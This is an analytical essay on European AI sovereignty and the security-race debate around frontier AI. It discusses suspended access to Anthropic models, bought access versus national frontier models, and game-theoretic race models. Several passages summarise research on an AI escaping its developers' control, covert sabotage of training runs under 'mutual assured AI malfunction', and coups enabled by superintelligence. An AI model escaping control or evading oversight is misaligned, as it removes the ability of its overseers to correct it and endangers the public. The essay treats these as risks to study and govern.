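A product can be sovereign in the demanding sense at one layer but not even in the modest sense at another. Only EU residents run Amazon's European cloud, but Amazon owns it. The Australian company Sovereign Australia AI offers local data centres and models that run on Nvidia's chips. Politicians may find electricity the easiest layer to forget. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, a research centre, says in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* that German power generation has fallen back to its 1985 level. Clemens Fuest, who heads the Ifo economic institute in Munich, would reopen closed power stations if necessary, according to krone.at's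 *Europa macht sich durch KI-Abhängigkeit verwundbar*.

The layers also differ in how quickly losing access causes harm. When an American company closes an account, the service stops that day. If the US government blocks chip exports, chips already installed generally keep working, and the harm builds up over years as they age and demand grows. A government that worries mainly about a sudden crisis should probably secure a usable model and the power to run it long before it pays for a chip factory.

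### Self-sufficiency or usability in a conflict

One demanding definition of sovereign AI requires a country to produce every layer of the technology at home. South Korea's "full-stack" ambition comes closest to it. Thorsten Holz of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy rejects self-sufficiency as the standard. According to The Decoder, he told the German Science Media Center that digital sovereignty means being able to use critical technology even during geopolitical conflicts. *Technologiesouveränität im europäischen Kontext*, a study for the Austrian ministry BMIMI, similarly defines technological sovereignty as the ability to develop or obtain critical technologies without one-sided structural dependence, and explicitly excludes autarky as a goal.

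The definitions lead to opposite conclusions for the defence ministry that wanted a translation model. An American open-weight model on the ministry's own servers fails the home-production test but passes Holz's. A national model that a local firm trains and runs in a rented American data centre passes the home-production test but fails Holz's, because the data centre's owner can cut off access.

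Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, calls a technology that "you don't produce yourself and can only use with permission" a dependency. This combines two separate conditions, since a country can use some technology it did not produce without anyone's permission. The Decoder objects that self-hosted Chinese models would only replace one dependency with another. Austria would still depend on China for future versions, and a ministry might reasonably distrust the model itself, but the Chinese government could not switch off a copy hosted in Austria.

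Holz's definition is more useful, though it leaves out how long the conflict lasts. A ministry could manage for a month with a model it had already downloaded. After three years without updates, that model might be far behind what everyone else was using, including the people attacking the ministry's network. The case for training models at home is therefore stronger when a country expects a longer conflict.

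### The European proposals

Several European researchers want Europe to build its own AI. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich calls for an "Airbus moment", after the aircraft maker that European countries built up together to compete with American manufacturers. She wants joint investment in general-purpose models, chip design and energy-efficient computing, and warns that latecomers will have almost no room to shape the result. The comparison makes the political point well, but an airliner can sell for decades while a model falls behind within months, so the partners would have to keep paying for new models indefinitely.

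Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen wants Europe to have more than one home-grown developer, since the firms that publish their weights today may stop doing so. This is a good argument against relying on downloaded models indefinitely. Having several providers would also protect Europe if one of them failed, but it fits poorly with Kutyniok's proposal to pool money, which favours one large effort. There may not be enough money for both.

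Daniel Abbou, who runs the German AI industry's lobby group, complains in ZDFheute's *Wie leicht Trump uns die Ampeln abschalten könnte* that Germany spreads its funding over many small projects. He thinks Europe could catch up in five to ten years if countries built different components and combined them. His members would presumably receive some of the funding. Geiping is more pessimistic, saying that Mistral has "fallen far behind" in the past two years and that any new company would lack the large data centres and power it needed.

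The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) appeared on 7 July, less than four weeks after the suspension. Much of it concerns access to models built by others. By the end of 2026 the Commission plans to publish a blueprint with criteria for deciding which European organisations should get access to models with advanced hacking and defensive skills. The blueprint should also set out what the EU will do if a company or a foreign government withdraws such a model. It would place no new obligations on the companies. The Commission will also consider buying access jointly with member states.

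These measures fit Holz's definition, but the Commission goes further, writing that the EU "must develop its own sovereign general-purpose frontier AI capabilities" or remain a user of systems that "others can suddenly switch off". It has given a consortium called EUROPA time on public supercomputers to develop an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages. It expects the full effort to need hundreds of billions of euros, more than public money can cover, and is consulting on a European investment fund to attract private capital. By comparison, the EU is putting about €200 million into AI for cybersecurity research under its current long-term budget.

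The European Commission argues that failing to build may cost even more than building, and that this cost will rise each year as the capability gap widens, but it does not estimate the cost. Earlier in the same plan, it notes that open-source models are closing in on the frontier. If they continue to do so, Europe can download much of what it needs, and the case for spending hundreds of billions depends heavily on Hein's fear that these models will stop being available to download.

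### Is sovereignty only a slogan?

Sevenard and Cook (2026), in *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*, accuse European leaders of confusing the power to make rules with the power to build. They call autonomy hollow without chips, cheap and continuous electricity, data centres, capital and well-paid specialists, which they say no procurement rule can create. Küsters, in *US Access Ban on Anthropic’s Fable/Mythos 5*, also warns Europe against "unrealistic plans". The critics' case is helped by how vague the word "sovereign" is, since a seller can apply it to almost anything.

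Wildberger answered this charge in Berlin, saying that sovereignty is the ability to act, not a slogan. He accepts that countries will go on depending on one another, but wants to end one-sided dependence. He also concedes much of what Sevenard and Cook say, admitting that Europe has mostly used and regulated software, clouds and chips that others shaped.

His reply is convincing where a government can name the service it wants to protect, the supplier it might lose and how long it could cope without that supplier. The German measures he listed meet that standard unevenly. Data-centre capacity is due to double to 6 gigawatts by 2030, which would help Germany run models during a dispute if German users get the computing time. The first component of the planned national software platform, a digital wallet due in January 2027, may well be useful but would not replace a model that a foreign supplier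 had withdrawn.

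## The case for market-led development and bought access

The European Commission expects a sovereign frontier model to need hundreds of billions of euros. Defenders of market-led development point out that private companies already spend sums like that to win customers, so a government can buy access to their models for a tiny fraction of the development cost. If a model disappoints, the company's shareholders lose money and the government switches to another supplier. On this view, the United States should choose among its AI companies as a customer instead of directing them, and countries without such companies should buy access instead of trying to build their own.

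### Who pays for the frontier

Anthropic's accounts show that the state is a small customer. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had revenue of $17 billion in the three months to September, according to an amended prospectus it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission as it prepared to sell shares to the public. The agreement Anthropic signed with the Pentagon in July 2025 was worth at most $200 million over its whole life, about 1.2 per cent of that quarter's revenue.

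When the two sides agreed the Pentagon's $200 million ceiling, it equalled about 14 per cent of Anthropic's $1.4 billion revenue for the third quarter of 2025. The growth since then came from businesses. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier. Around 250 of them each brought in at least $10 million, so any 20 of those together matched or exceeded the Pentagon's ceiling in a single year. Government contracts provide less than 1 per cent of annual revenue, as Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports, though President Trump had ordered federal agencies in February to stop using the company's models.

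Spending on construction is harder to compare. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $46 billion for AI infrastructure that the government would own, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. Anthropic's commitments are more than 19 times that request, but they extend through 2045, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* puts the amount due in the next 12 months at $70 billion. The $46 billion is about two-thirds of that, although the government might take longer than a year to spend it. The federal government doesn't fund frontier development today, but it could become one of the larger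 builders of data centres if Congress approved the request.

Sales also pay for only part of frontier development. Anthropic's sales covered about 97 per cent of its operating expenses in the third quarter, and the company blamed the shortfall mainly on compute it had bought at high prices under short-term deals. Four more quarters at that level would bring in $68 billion, slightly less than the $70 billion in bills coming due, even before any salaries. Anthropic could also draw on $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Investors are in effect funding the company in expectation of future sales, but Nolan reports that quarterly growth slowed from about 144 to about 47 per cent, and that price cuts and discounts cost some $600 million.

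This is mostly reassuring for a government that only buys access, because other people carry the risk. If investors lost patience, though, the government could keep using the models on sale but might find nobody willing to finance the next ones.

### Buying instead of copying

Anton Leicht makes the fullest argument for bought access in *Import Imperatives*. Leicht is a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment and writes about "middle powers", by which he means countries other than the United States and China. He has also co-written a report on how Washington could promote AI exports to its allies.

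Leicht agrees with advocates of sovereign AI that middle powers need very good models. Firms with weaker ones could lose business to foreign competitors, and AI-written legal challenges and regulatory filings could overwhelm government offices. Criminals and hostile states will have nearly the best systems because they can steal them or download something close. But he thinks middle powers lack the capital, energy, chips and talent to compete, and the revenue to fund the next round of development. The target also keeps moving, and even their most ambitious projects, he writes, promise only to match the computing capacity America had a year ago.

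Leicht worries more about a half-funded national champion than about having none. A minister who has put a few hundred million into a local developer hears that things are going well and waits another year, because admitting failure would be embarrassing. The government is also tempted to tax or regulate rivals to create demand for the local product. Leicht's example is the French state's video-call software. He jokes that civil servants spend the first five minutes of each meeting trying to log in and then telephone each other.

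In *Against Comparative Advantage*, a former British official writing as featuresandtargets worries that this sort of advice resembles the World Bank's doubts that South Korea, then a poor country, should make steel at all. South Korea became one of the world's leading producers. The comparison has some weight because the official served on the British taskforce that rejected a publicly funded "BritGPT". Still, a late entrant to steel could buy the same furnaces as its competitors and undercut them on wages, while a late entrant to frontier AI has no obvious cost advantage and has to match rivals whose spending on computing rises every year.

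Leicht doesn't think an ordinary subscription is enough. Suppliers change their prices and products often, and a single firm abroad has little power to negotiate. He wants national governments to sign long-term framework agreements with developers, which would set the terms for public bodies and private companies alike. Most of the detail concerns what could go wrong:

- The supplier may raise prices or quietly offer a worse model. The remedy is software that lets the customer swap one model for another, and data centres that are not built around a single developer.
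- The supplier may ration its service when computing power is short, because it would rather train its next model or serve customers at home. Nobody can stockpile AI answers as they stockpile oil, so Leicht recommends buying from data centres in several countries and having some at home.
- A government may order the supplier to stop. Leicht thinks no affordable policy removes this danger. He suggests secure domestic machines for national security work and a weaker developer in a friendly country, such as Mistral, as a joint fallback.

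These remedies overlap with the modest forms of sovereign AI. Leicht disagrees with the European Commission about whether a country needs to produce the best model, but much less about whether it should be able to manage without one for a while.

### Röttger's bargain

Days after the June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models, Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute reached a similar conclusion in statements The Decoder collected. He doesn't believe Europe can compete with the United States on models like those, and doubts that more investment in European AI is the answer. He would secure access through contracts, tie them to investment in data centres, and back them with credible threats in trade policy.

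A contract lets the buyer sue the company if it withdraws access for commercial reasons. Investment in data centres gives the company something to lose, because compute is its scarcest resource. Neither binds the US government, whose orders override private contracts, so the plan depends entirely on the trade threat to deter Washington from cutting off access.

Leicht told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, that in return for helping a developer build data centres, a country making such a deal should ask for guaranteed access to the developer's models on terms at least as good as those American commercial customers get. He doesn't think the United Arab Emirates could ask for this, because persuading Washington to let it import the chips was difficult enough. It therefore gained less security from its data centres than their size suggests.

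Jonas Geiping's doubts about European power and data centres weaken the case for this bargain as well as the case for building a European frontier model. Data centres built in Europe would need the electricity that he says Germany lacks. If Europe is short of power, it also has less to offer a company looking for computing capacity. Funding power stations would help under either plan.

ASML is a discouraging precedent for the trade threat. The Dutch company is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so Europe could hardly have a stronger bargaining asset. But the blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, finds that it brought almost no leverage in negotiations over export controls and attracted more American pressure, because Washington could retaliate through security, finance and trade. guywj would therefore pool the assets of several countries, including Dutch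 chip machines, South Korean memory chips, Japanese equipment and Canadian and Norwegian energy. No such coalition exists. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*, the EU joined the American-led supply-chain group Pax Silica in late June 2026, within weeks of the order against Anthropic, though France had at first opposed joining. Joining so soon probably made European trade threats less credible.

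Chatham House describes a different way to secure access, in which a country commits fully to either the American or the Chinese system in exchange for guaranteed supply and lower costs. This might suit a state with nothing to bargain with, but it is hard to combine with Röttger's approach, because a country that has given up its alternatives can't credibly threaten to use them.

### What European companies choose

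European companies mostly behave as the market-led view predicts. Several told Raconteur or announced in 2026 that they mix suppliers. Siemens uses the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen along with American and European ones, and Renault works with Google, Microsoft, Mistral and DeepSeek. SAP, Europe's largest software company, wrote in June that fully local infrastructure "may be neither feasible nor desirable". Suppliers of sovereign products also rely on American technology. In May, Thales signed a partnership with Google's cloud business for a sovereign cloud in Germany.

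Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, sees exceptions where trade secrets or geopolitics matter. He thinks such concerns probably explain why ASML bought a stake in Mistral. Regulated industries such as finance and energy also care more. This evidence is stronger on what companies do than on why they do it, since much of it comes from expert opinion and from firms with products to sell. The managers of a car company have little reason to consider the harm to the rest of the country if everyone loses the same supplier at once. Their choices are therefore a fair guide to which models work best, but a poor basis for deciding how much a state should spend to protect against such a loss.

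The German translation company DeepL is a possible counterexample to the idea that these choices are free. It trained its own models, processed customers' data on its own servers in Germany and Iceland, and marketed itself on privacy. In April 2026 it told paying customers that it would start using Amazon's cloud as well. Kaltheuner and Saari (2026), in *How AI Keeps Europe Hooked on US Cloud*, attribute the decision to the structure of the market. DeepL's multinational customers want fast service everywhere, and no European cloud company can provide it on Amazon's scale. Building its own data centres would have loaded DeepL with debt before a planned stock-market listing, and Amazon's online marketplace gave it a way to reach customers.

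In *How Europe Can Escape a Captured AI Ecosystem* (2026), the same two writers argue that even successful European AI firms pass much of their value to American laboratories and cloud companies. They also warn that if Europe builds data centres for running models, it may subsidise American developers, the only customers large enough to fill them. Röttger would presumably accept some of that in exchange for access. The disagreement is about what Europe wants. A country can tolerate profits going abroad, as it does with oil, if it wants its hospitals and factories to use good AI, but not if it wants its own AI industry.

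Meyers says supporters of "buy European" rules would answer that short-term pain brings European suppliers the customers they need to grow and become competitive. The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act causes little of that pain for now, because it directly affects only public purchasing, and Meyers expects nearly all foreign cloud companies to qualify if they show that they protect European interests. In *Keeping Europe’s Technological Choices Open*, Ballesteros favours neither side fully. He argues that buying European for its own sake is not enough and that Europe needs the leverage to make dependence mutual.

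### If access is withdrawn

The June suspension seriously weakened this position and changed the mind of its best advocate. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht writes that the evidence increasingly points to the worst case, in which the frontier matters enormously and America is unreliable. He now thinks a country that wants real independence has to compete at the frontier, and he calls anything less "sovereignty theatre". Reed, who interviewed him, reports his estimate that a group of allied democracies would need about $500 billion over four years to do so. That is $125 billion a year, nearly twice what Anthropic has committed to pay in the next 12 months.

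His earlier argument still has some force. He compared a complete cut-off to a nuclear option because it would ruin the exporting country's reputation and its companies' business. Washington did lift the restrictions on Anthropic, but the company warns investors that similar action could happen again. A government willing to accept this damage for a few weeks may do so at the worst possible moment for its allies. Küsters adds that the order gives foreign customers a reason to switch to Chinese open-weight models, which Washington presumably wants even less.

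Buyers can reduce the damage without matching American spending. In *EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2*, Barczentewicz proposes using smaller models where they are good enough and continuing to bargain for access to the best ones where they aren't. guywj argues that a coalition to bargain and a coalition to build would probably fail in the same way, with the United States picking off members one at a time. If the allies try bargaining first, they will learn whether they can stay united before they spend $500 billion on building.

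None of this helps much if weaker models prove inadequate for ordinary work. Geiping warns that a cut-off during a diplomatic quarrel could hurt companies as well as armies, so the more fully a country follows the advice to buy the best models, the more it stands to lose if it loses access.

### Needs that private customers don't share

A company that earns less than 1 per cent of its income from government can refuse a government's terms without losing much money, and it can put a bank's request ahead of a ministry's when computing power is scarce. The state's small contribution makes buying look cheap, but it also gives the state little influence as a customer.

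Defenders of the market can point to competition as a partial answer, since other contractors took over Project Maven when Google left. Much of what an army needs from AI, such as translation, programming and document search, is also what companies need. A government can pay for the rest. Leicht's secure data centres are one example, and the $46 billion request fits the same approach if officials use the machines to run models they have bought. Protecting the models from spies probably requires a rule that binds every developer, but such a rule is compatible with market-led development.

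This approach does not work where no commercial product comes close to meeting a government's needs. A navy that wants a model to recognise submarines from classified sonar recordings will have to supply the data and fund the training itself, because such a model has no commercial market.

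## The case against treating AI as a security race

Advocates of state direction and defenders of the market disagree about who should pay for frontier AI, but most want their own country to have it first. Critics of the security race object to the rush to develop it, though most accept that AI matters for defence. They argue that rivals who fear losing will take risks that none would take without competition, and that a government increases the danger when it treats the contest as a matter of national survival.

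### A race in which safety costs speed

Much of this argument goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short report from Oxford University that models several teams competing to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a capability, drawn at random from between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI first, and the probability of avoiding disaster equals that team's safety level. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30 per cent chance of disaster, however careful the losers were.

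A team gets 1 point for building a successful AI and nothing if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 point minus its "enmity" towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 1, and neither knows how capable either of them is. If both choose total safety, each has an even chance of winning and there is no disaster. But a team that cuts its safety level by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about 0.01, which gains it about 0.01 points. It also adds a 1 per cent chance of disaster in the half of cases where it wins, which loses it about 0.005 points. The team therefore gains overall by cutting safety, and the other team has the same reason to cut. A win is worth less as safety falls, and the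 gain stops exceeding the loss once both teams have come down to 0.5. Neither can then do better by changing only its own safety level, which makes this a Nash equilibrium. Each team still wins half the time, as it would with total safety, but there is now a 50 per cent chance of disaster.

With n teams, an enmity of e and a maximum capability of µ, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least as large as en. Armstrong and colleagues derive a different formula for teams that know one another's capabilities. With the maximum capability still at 1, the two formulas give these results:

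| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | Chance of disaster if everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

Disaster becomes more likely with more teams, more hostility between them and, more surprisingly, more knowledge of the teams' progress. A leader who can see a rival close behind takes almost no precautions, while a team that knows neither its own progress nor its rivals' takes moderate ones.

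The model assumes that teams choose once, that nobody outside the race can impose a minimum standard, and that precautions only slow a team down, so these percentages are not forecasts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputes the last assumption. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices attract recruits and other companies then copy them. But Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", as quoted in *Same Song, New Ticker* from the newsletter Tech Trenches. Companies list even remote risks in a prospectus, but this one fits the model, and precautions probably both slow a company down and help it recruit and influence others.

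The model gives the security framing mixed support. A government raises enmity when it tells its researchers that a rival's victory would end the country's independence, but it reduces the number of teams when it merges its laboratories into one national project. If five companies with an enmity of 0.5 become two national projects with an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster falls from 60 to 50 per cent when nobody knows anyone's capability, and stays at about 67 per cent when everyone knows everyone's. But if the companies' enmity had been only 0.2, their race would have been safe if nobody knew anyone's capability, and the change to two national projects would have created the danger.

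Aschenbrenner's argument that a long lead gives the leader time for caution is also partly right. When teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A bigger lead allows more precautions, but a team with twice the enmity needs twice the lead to be equally careful.

Later modellers disagree about whether fear of disaster can slow the racers. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes players who race however large the catastrophe would be. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. They race when the danger is low, but greater danger, faster progress on safety and more patience favour restraint. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews this literature and notes that hidden capabilities make restraint harder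 to sustain. This is compatible with the finding of Armstrong and colleagues, which suits teams that cannot cooperate. Such teams may be safer not knowing who is ahead, but teams that have agreed to slow down need to see that the others are doing so.

### The trap in the argument for racing

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept Aschenbrenner's premises for the sake of argument and try to show that those premises undermine his conclusion. They write that a state has reason to race only if superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and governments understand this and put their own survival first. They then ask what a rival government with those beliefs would do.

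China or Russia would probably try to stop an American project to gain a decisive advantage through AI. Such an advantage over a nuclear power has to include the ability to prevent nuclear retaliation, so either country would see the project as a threat to its existence. Either might attack the data centres before the work was finished, with hackers, conventional weapons or even a limited nuclear strike. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the runners-up regularly resorted to direct military conflict.

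They consider and reject three ways out. If rivals have not recognised the implications of superintelligence, the United States has no need to race them. Washington could try to hide the project, but its electricity use, supply chains and staff would probably reveal it. If a rival holds back because it expects to win, the race is too close to leave anyone time for safety.

If Chinese spies can copy American AI work, China keeps pace and the United States gains little. If they can't, China has a stronger reason to attack. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner, whose main reason for wanting a government project is that it could keep spies out.

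Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence also imply a higher risk of losing control of it, whatever that risk would otherwise be. They take no position on how likely loss of control is overall. A system that could defeat every army would also threaten its owner if it escaped control. It would give a decisive lead only if its abilities improved too fast for other countries to catch up, which would leave its developers very little time to adapt their controls.

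Katzke and Futerman also warn that a superintelligent system would make a coup much easier, because the few people in command of it could overpower domestic opponents as easily as foreign ones. Aschenbrenner trusts the American constitution to restrain these leaders. Katzke and Futerman reply that officials would run the project quickly and in secret, without the public scrutiny that makes those restraints work.

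Many advocates of racing treat AI competition as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this a central tenet of the racing view and dispute it in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They think racing brings smaller benefits than its advocates expect and makes opponents more likely to race too. Katzke and Futerman instead propose a "trust dilemma", in which each side prefers to race only if the other does. In their illustration, both sides get 10 points if neither races and 1 point if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing.

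With those numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. But this conclusion depends on the payoffs chosen. If winning alone were worth 9 points, the state would have to be more than 50 per cent sure that its rival would hold back. If winning alone were worth 12, it should race whatever it expected its rival to do. Someone who fears losing control of the technology will rate winning alone low, while someone who trusts the engineers but dreads Chinese domination will rate it high.

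Katzke and Futerman recommend an agreement with inspections, not a unilateral halt. They concede that an American government that cared most about survival would build superintelligence if it saw a 10 per cent chance of losing control by doing so and a 20 per cent chance that China would build it otherwise. They think inspections are feasible because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. That difference was doubtful in 2024 and is more so now. Companies train frontier models in commercial data centres and sell those same models to the public, so an inspector would struggle to tell a forbidden training run from one for a commercial product.

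An agreement between two governments would also not bind other developers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 projects on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. That count is less worrying than it sounds, because few of the 72 could pay for frontier training today. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues are more optimistic about agreements, and argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium.

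### Deterrence instead of a crash programme

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats AI as a security problem but opposes a Manhattan Project for AI. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI at Meta. They call superintelligence "inescapably a matter of national security" and want the United States to buy AI weapons and make its own advanced chips. But they think a secret desert compound would be visible to satellites, easy to attack, and in need of many Chinese nationals among its top researchers. They also write that China would not wait passively for the result.

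Hendrycks and colleagues predict sabotage, as Katzke and Futerman do, but see it as a way to keep the peace. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. No country can bid for total dominance because its rivals would disable the project first. The rivals could start by spying on the project and then quietly corrupt the training, much as the Stuxnet malware damaged Iran's nuclear programme. After that they could openly attack the cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the buildings. A buried data centre would take three to five times as long to build and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in total, and insiders could still sabotage it.

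Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect this balance to hold on its own. They want governments to build data centres far from cities, agree not to fortify them and make clear in advance how they would respond to a threatening project. The threat of sabotage would also give each side leverage to demand inspections. They reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it, and they expect states to break any treaty not backed by a threat of force. Katzke and Futerman also want inspections, but they rely on a shared fear of the outcome to make governments accept them.

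Hendrycks and colleagues agree with the critics that haste is dangerous. Before the first atomic test, Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's leaders, set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race would accept a risk of disaster above 10 per cent to avoid coming second. They also think that letting AI systems carry out AI research at full speed with today's safeguards would probably lead to a loss of control.

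Covert sabotage, the tactic Hendrycks and colleagues favour for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is a weak deterrent. They favour it because training runs often go wrong anyway, so the victim may never notice the attack and would then have no reason to retaliate. But a government that blames a software fault has not learned that its rival will stop it, and will simply try again. Open attacks would make the threat clear, but they would hit companies whose data centres may also be running software for banks and hospitals. Hendrycks and colleagues would spare sites that only run consumer services, which again requires inspectors who can tell those sites from the dangerous ones.

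Their plan also conflicts with Aschenbrenner's on secrecy. He wants laboratories sealed so that foreign intelligence services see nothing. The Chinese government would then have to guess how close the Americans were, and under MAIM, fear that they were close could lead it to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep model weights from terrorists while leaving great powers able to observe one another's projects. Defences that stop a terrorist group may well leave a large state a way in, but a company can't control which states use it.

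### Urgency and civil liberties

Katzke and Futerman warn that a system nobody has yet built could concentrate power. Civil-liberties groups have a similar worry about the AI that agencies use now. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to adopt AI faster. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, sets out its objections in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

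EPIC mainly objects that the memorandum replaced a Biden-era one, whose detailed accompanying framework banned some uses of AI, required extra scrutiny for others and listed the minimum steps agencies had to take to manage risk. The new memorandum mentions constitutional rights and privacy, but EPIC finds little in it to tell officials how to protect them. EPIC also objects to a phrase about the civil liberties of "American citizens", because the Constitution protects noncitizens in the United States too. This second objection is weaker because a phrase in a memorandum cannot remove anyone's constitutional rights, though officials might act on the narrower reading until a court corrected them.

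Two former officials, Michael Horowitz and Vinh Nguyen, are more sympathetic to the memorandum in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Horowitz, who worked on military technology at the Pentagon, sees more continuity than change in it. He approves of making commanders answerable for the AI they use, through a chain of command that runs up to an elected president, but doubts that many people trust this White House to apply the policy responsibly. Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency (NSA), wants Congress to write the limits on domestic surveillance into law.

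The Biden framework is evidence against the broadest version of the critics' case. It governed the same agencies while they were trying to stay ahead of China, so a government can treat AI as a security matter and still set written limits on how its agencies use it. The danger EPIC describes comes from officials who see such limits as a delay.

### Did security officials speed AI up or slow it down?

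If the critics are right, we would expect security officials mostly to urge developers on, and events in autumn 2026 offer some support for this. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

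The NSA, which breaks foreign codes and helps to protect American ones, seems to have tried to slow AI research on cryptography rather than speed it up. Anthropic and OpenAI had each found, while testing unreleased models, that some widely used internet encryption has mathematical flaws, and had told the government. The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The agency did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, a summary of a German report, describes a narrower request, under which small teams could continue if they coordinated closely with the agency.

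The companies did not announce a pause. In a joint statement on 5 December, which Anthropic (2026) published, they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that "slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries", and pointed out that other countries have laboratories. They wrote that they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They also brought forward their own systems' switch to newer codes, which do not share the weaknesses, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

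In this case a security agency asked for less research and two commercial companies replied that rivals would do it anyway, which is the reverse of what the critics would predict. But the NSA was probably concerned about secrecy, and keeping knowledge of a broken code within a small team does not slow the general improvement of the models that found the flaw. The agency wanted defensive work to go faster. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that on 2 December the NSA called for faster encryption upgrades, backed by eight technology companies. The White House later circulated the companies' joint statement, so any remaining disagreement did not lead to an open quarrel.

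The June order that took two Anthropic models off the market was another official restriction, but it stopped customers from using existing models. The clearest attempt to slow the training of new ones came from a company. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he gives two main reasons, to guard the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. He adds that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is roughly a ninth to a quarter of that lead.

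Amodei is not a critic of the security framing, and he rejects a full pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". His decision suggests that someone can hold that view and still give up part of a lead for safety. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, this is possible only when the lead is large or the enmity is low.

Sceptics doubt that Anthropic gave up much by delaying. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or can check the new one. Anthropic had already told investors in October, in its prospectus, about a delay of more than a month, and its products came out on time. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's effort to lead the field pushes its rivals to go faster. The prospectus is reasonable evidence that the company moved something, since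 a false statement in one carries legal risk. But the delay is better evidence that a company can choose to slow down than that the choice made much difference to the frontier.

Amodei also wants Congress to make every frontier laboratory wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait voluntarily. A legal rule would address the problem in the race model much better than a promise, because no American company could gain by skipping the wait. The rule would not bind Chinese developers, so a government that saw AI chiefly as a race against them would probably hesitate to pass it.

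### What a state can do that a company can't

Supporters of the security framing can reply that companies would keep competing for customers even if every defence ministry lost interest in AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, blames commercial incentives for making the dangers worse. Supporters can therefore argue that only the state is strong enough to make the race safer.

A government can help protect models from theft by holding every laboratory to one standard and sharing what its intelligence services know about the attackers. Katzke and Futerman's dilemma remains, because a rival that cannot steal a model may turn to sabotage. But a state would risk war over a data centre only if it believed that total defeat was close, and better security at today's laboratories does not suggest that. Better security also keeps models away from criminals, and stopping them does not risk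 a war between great powers.

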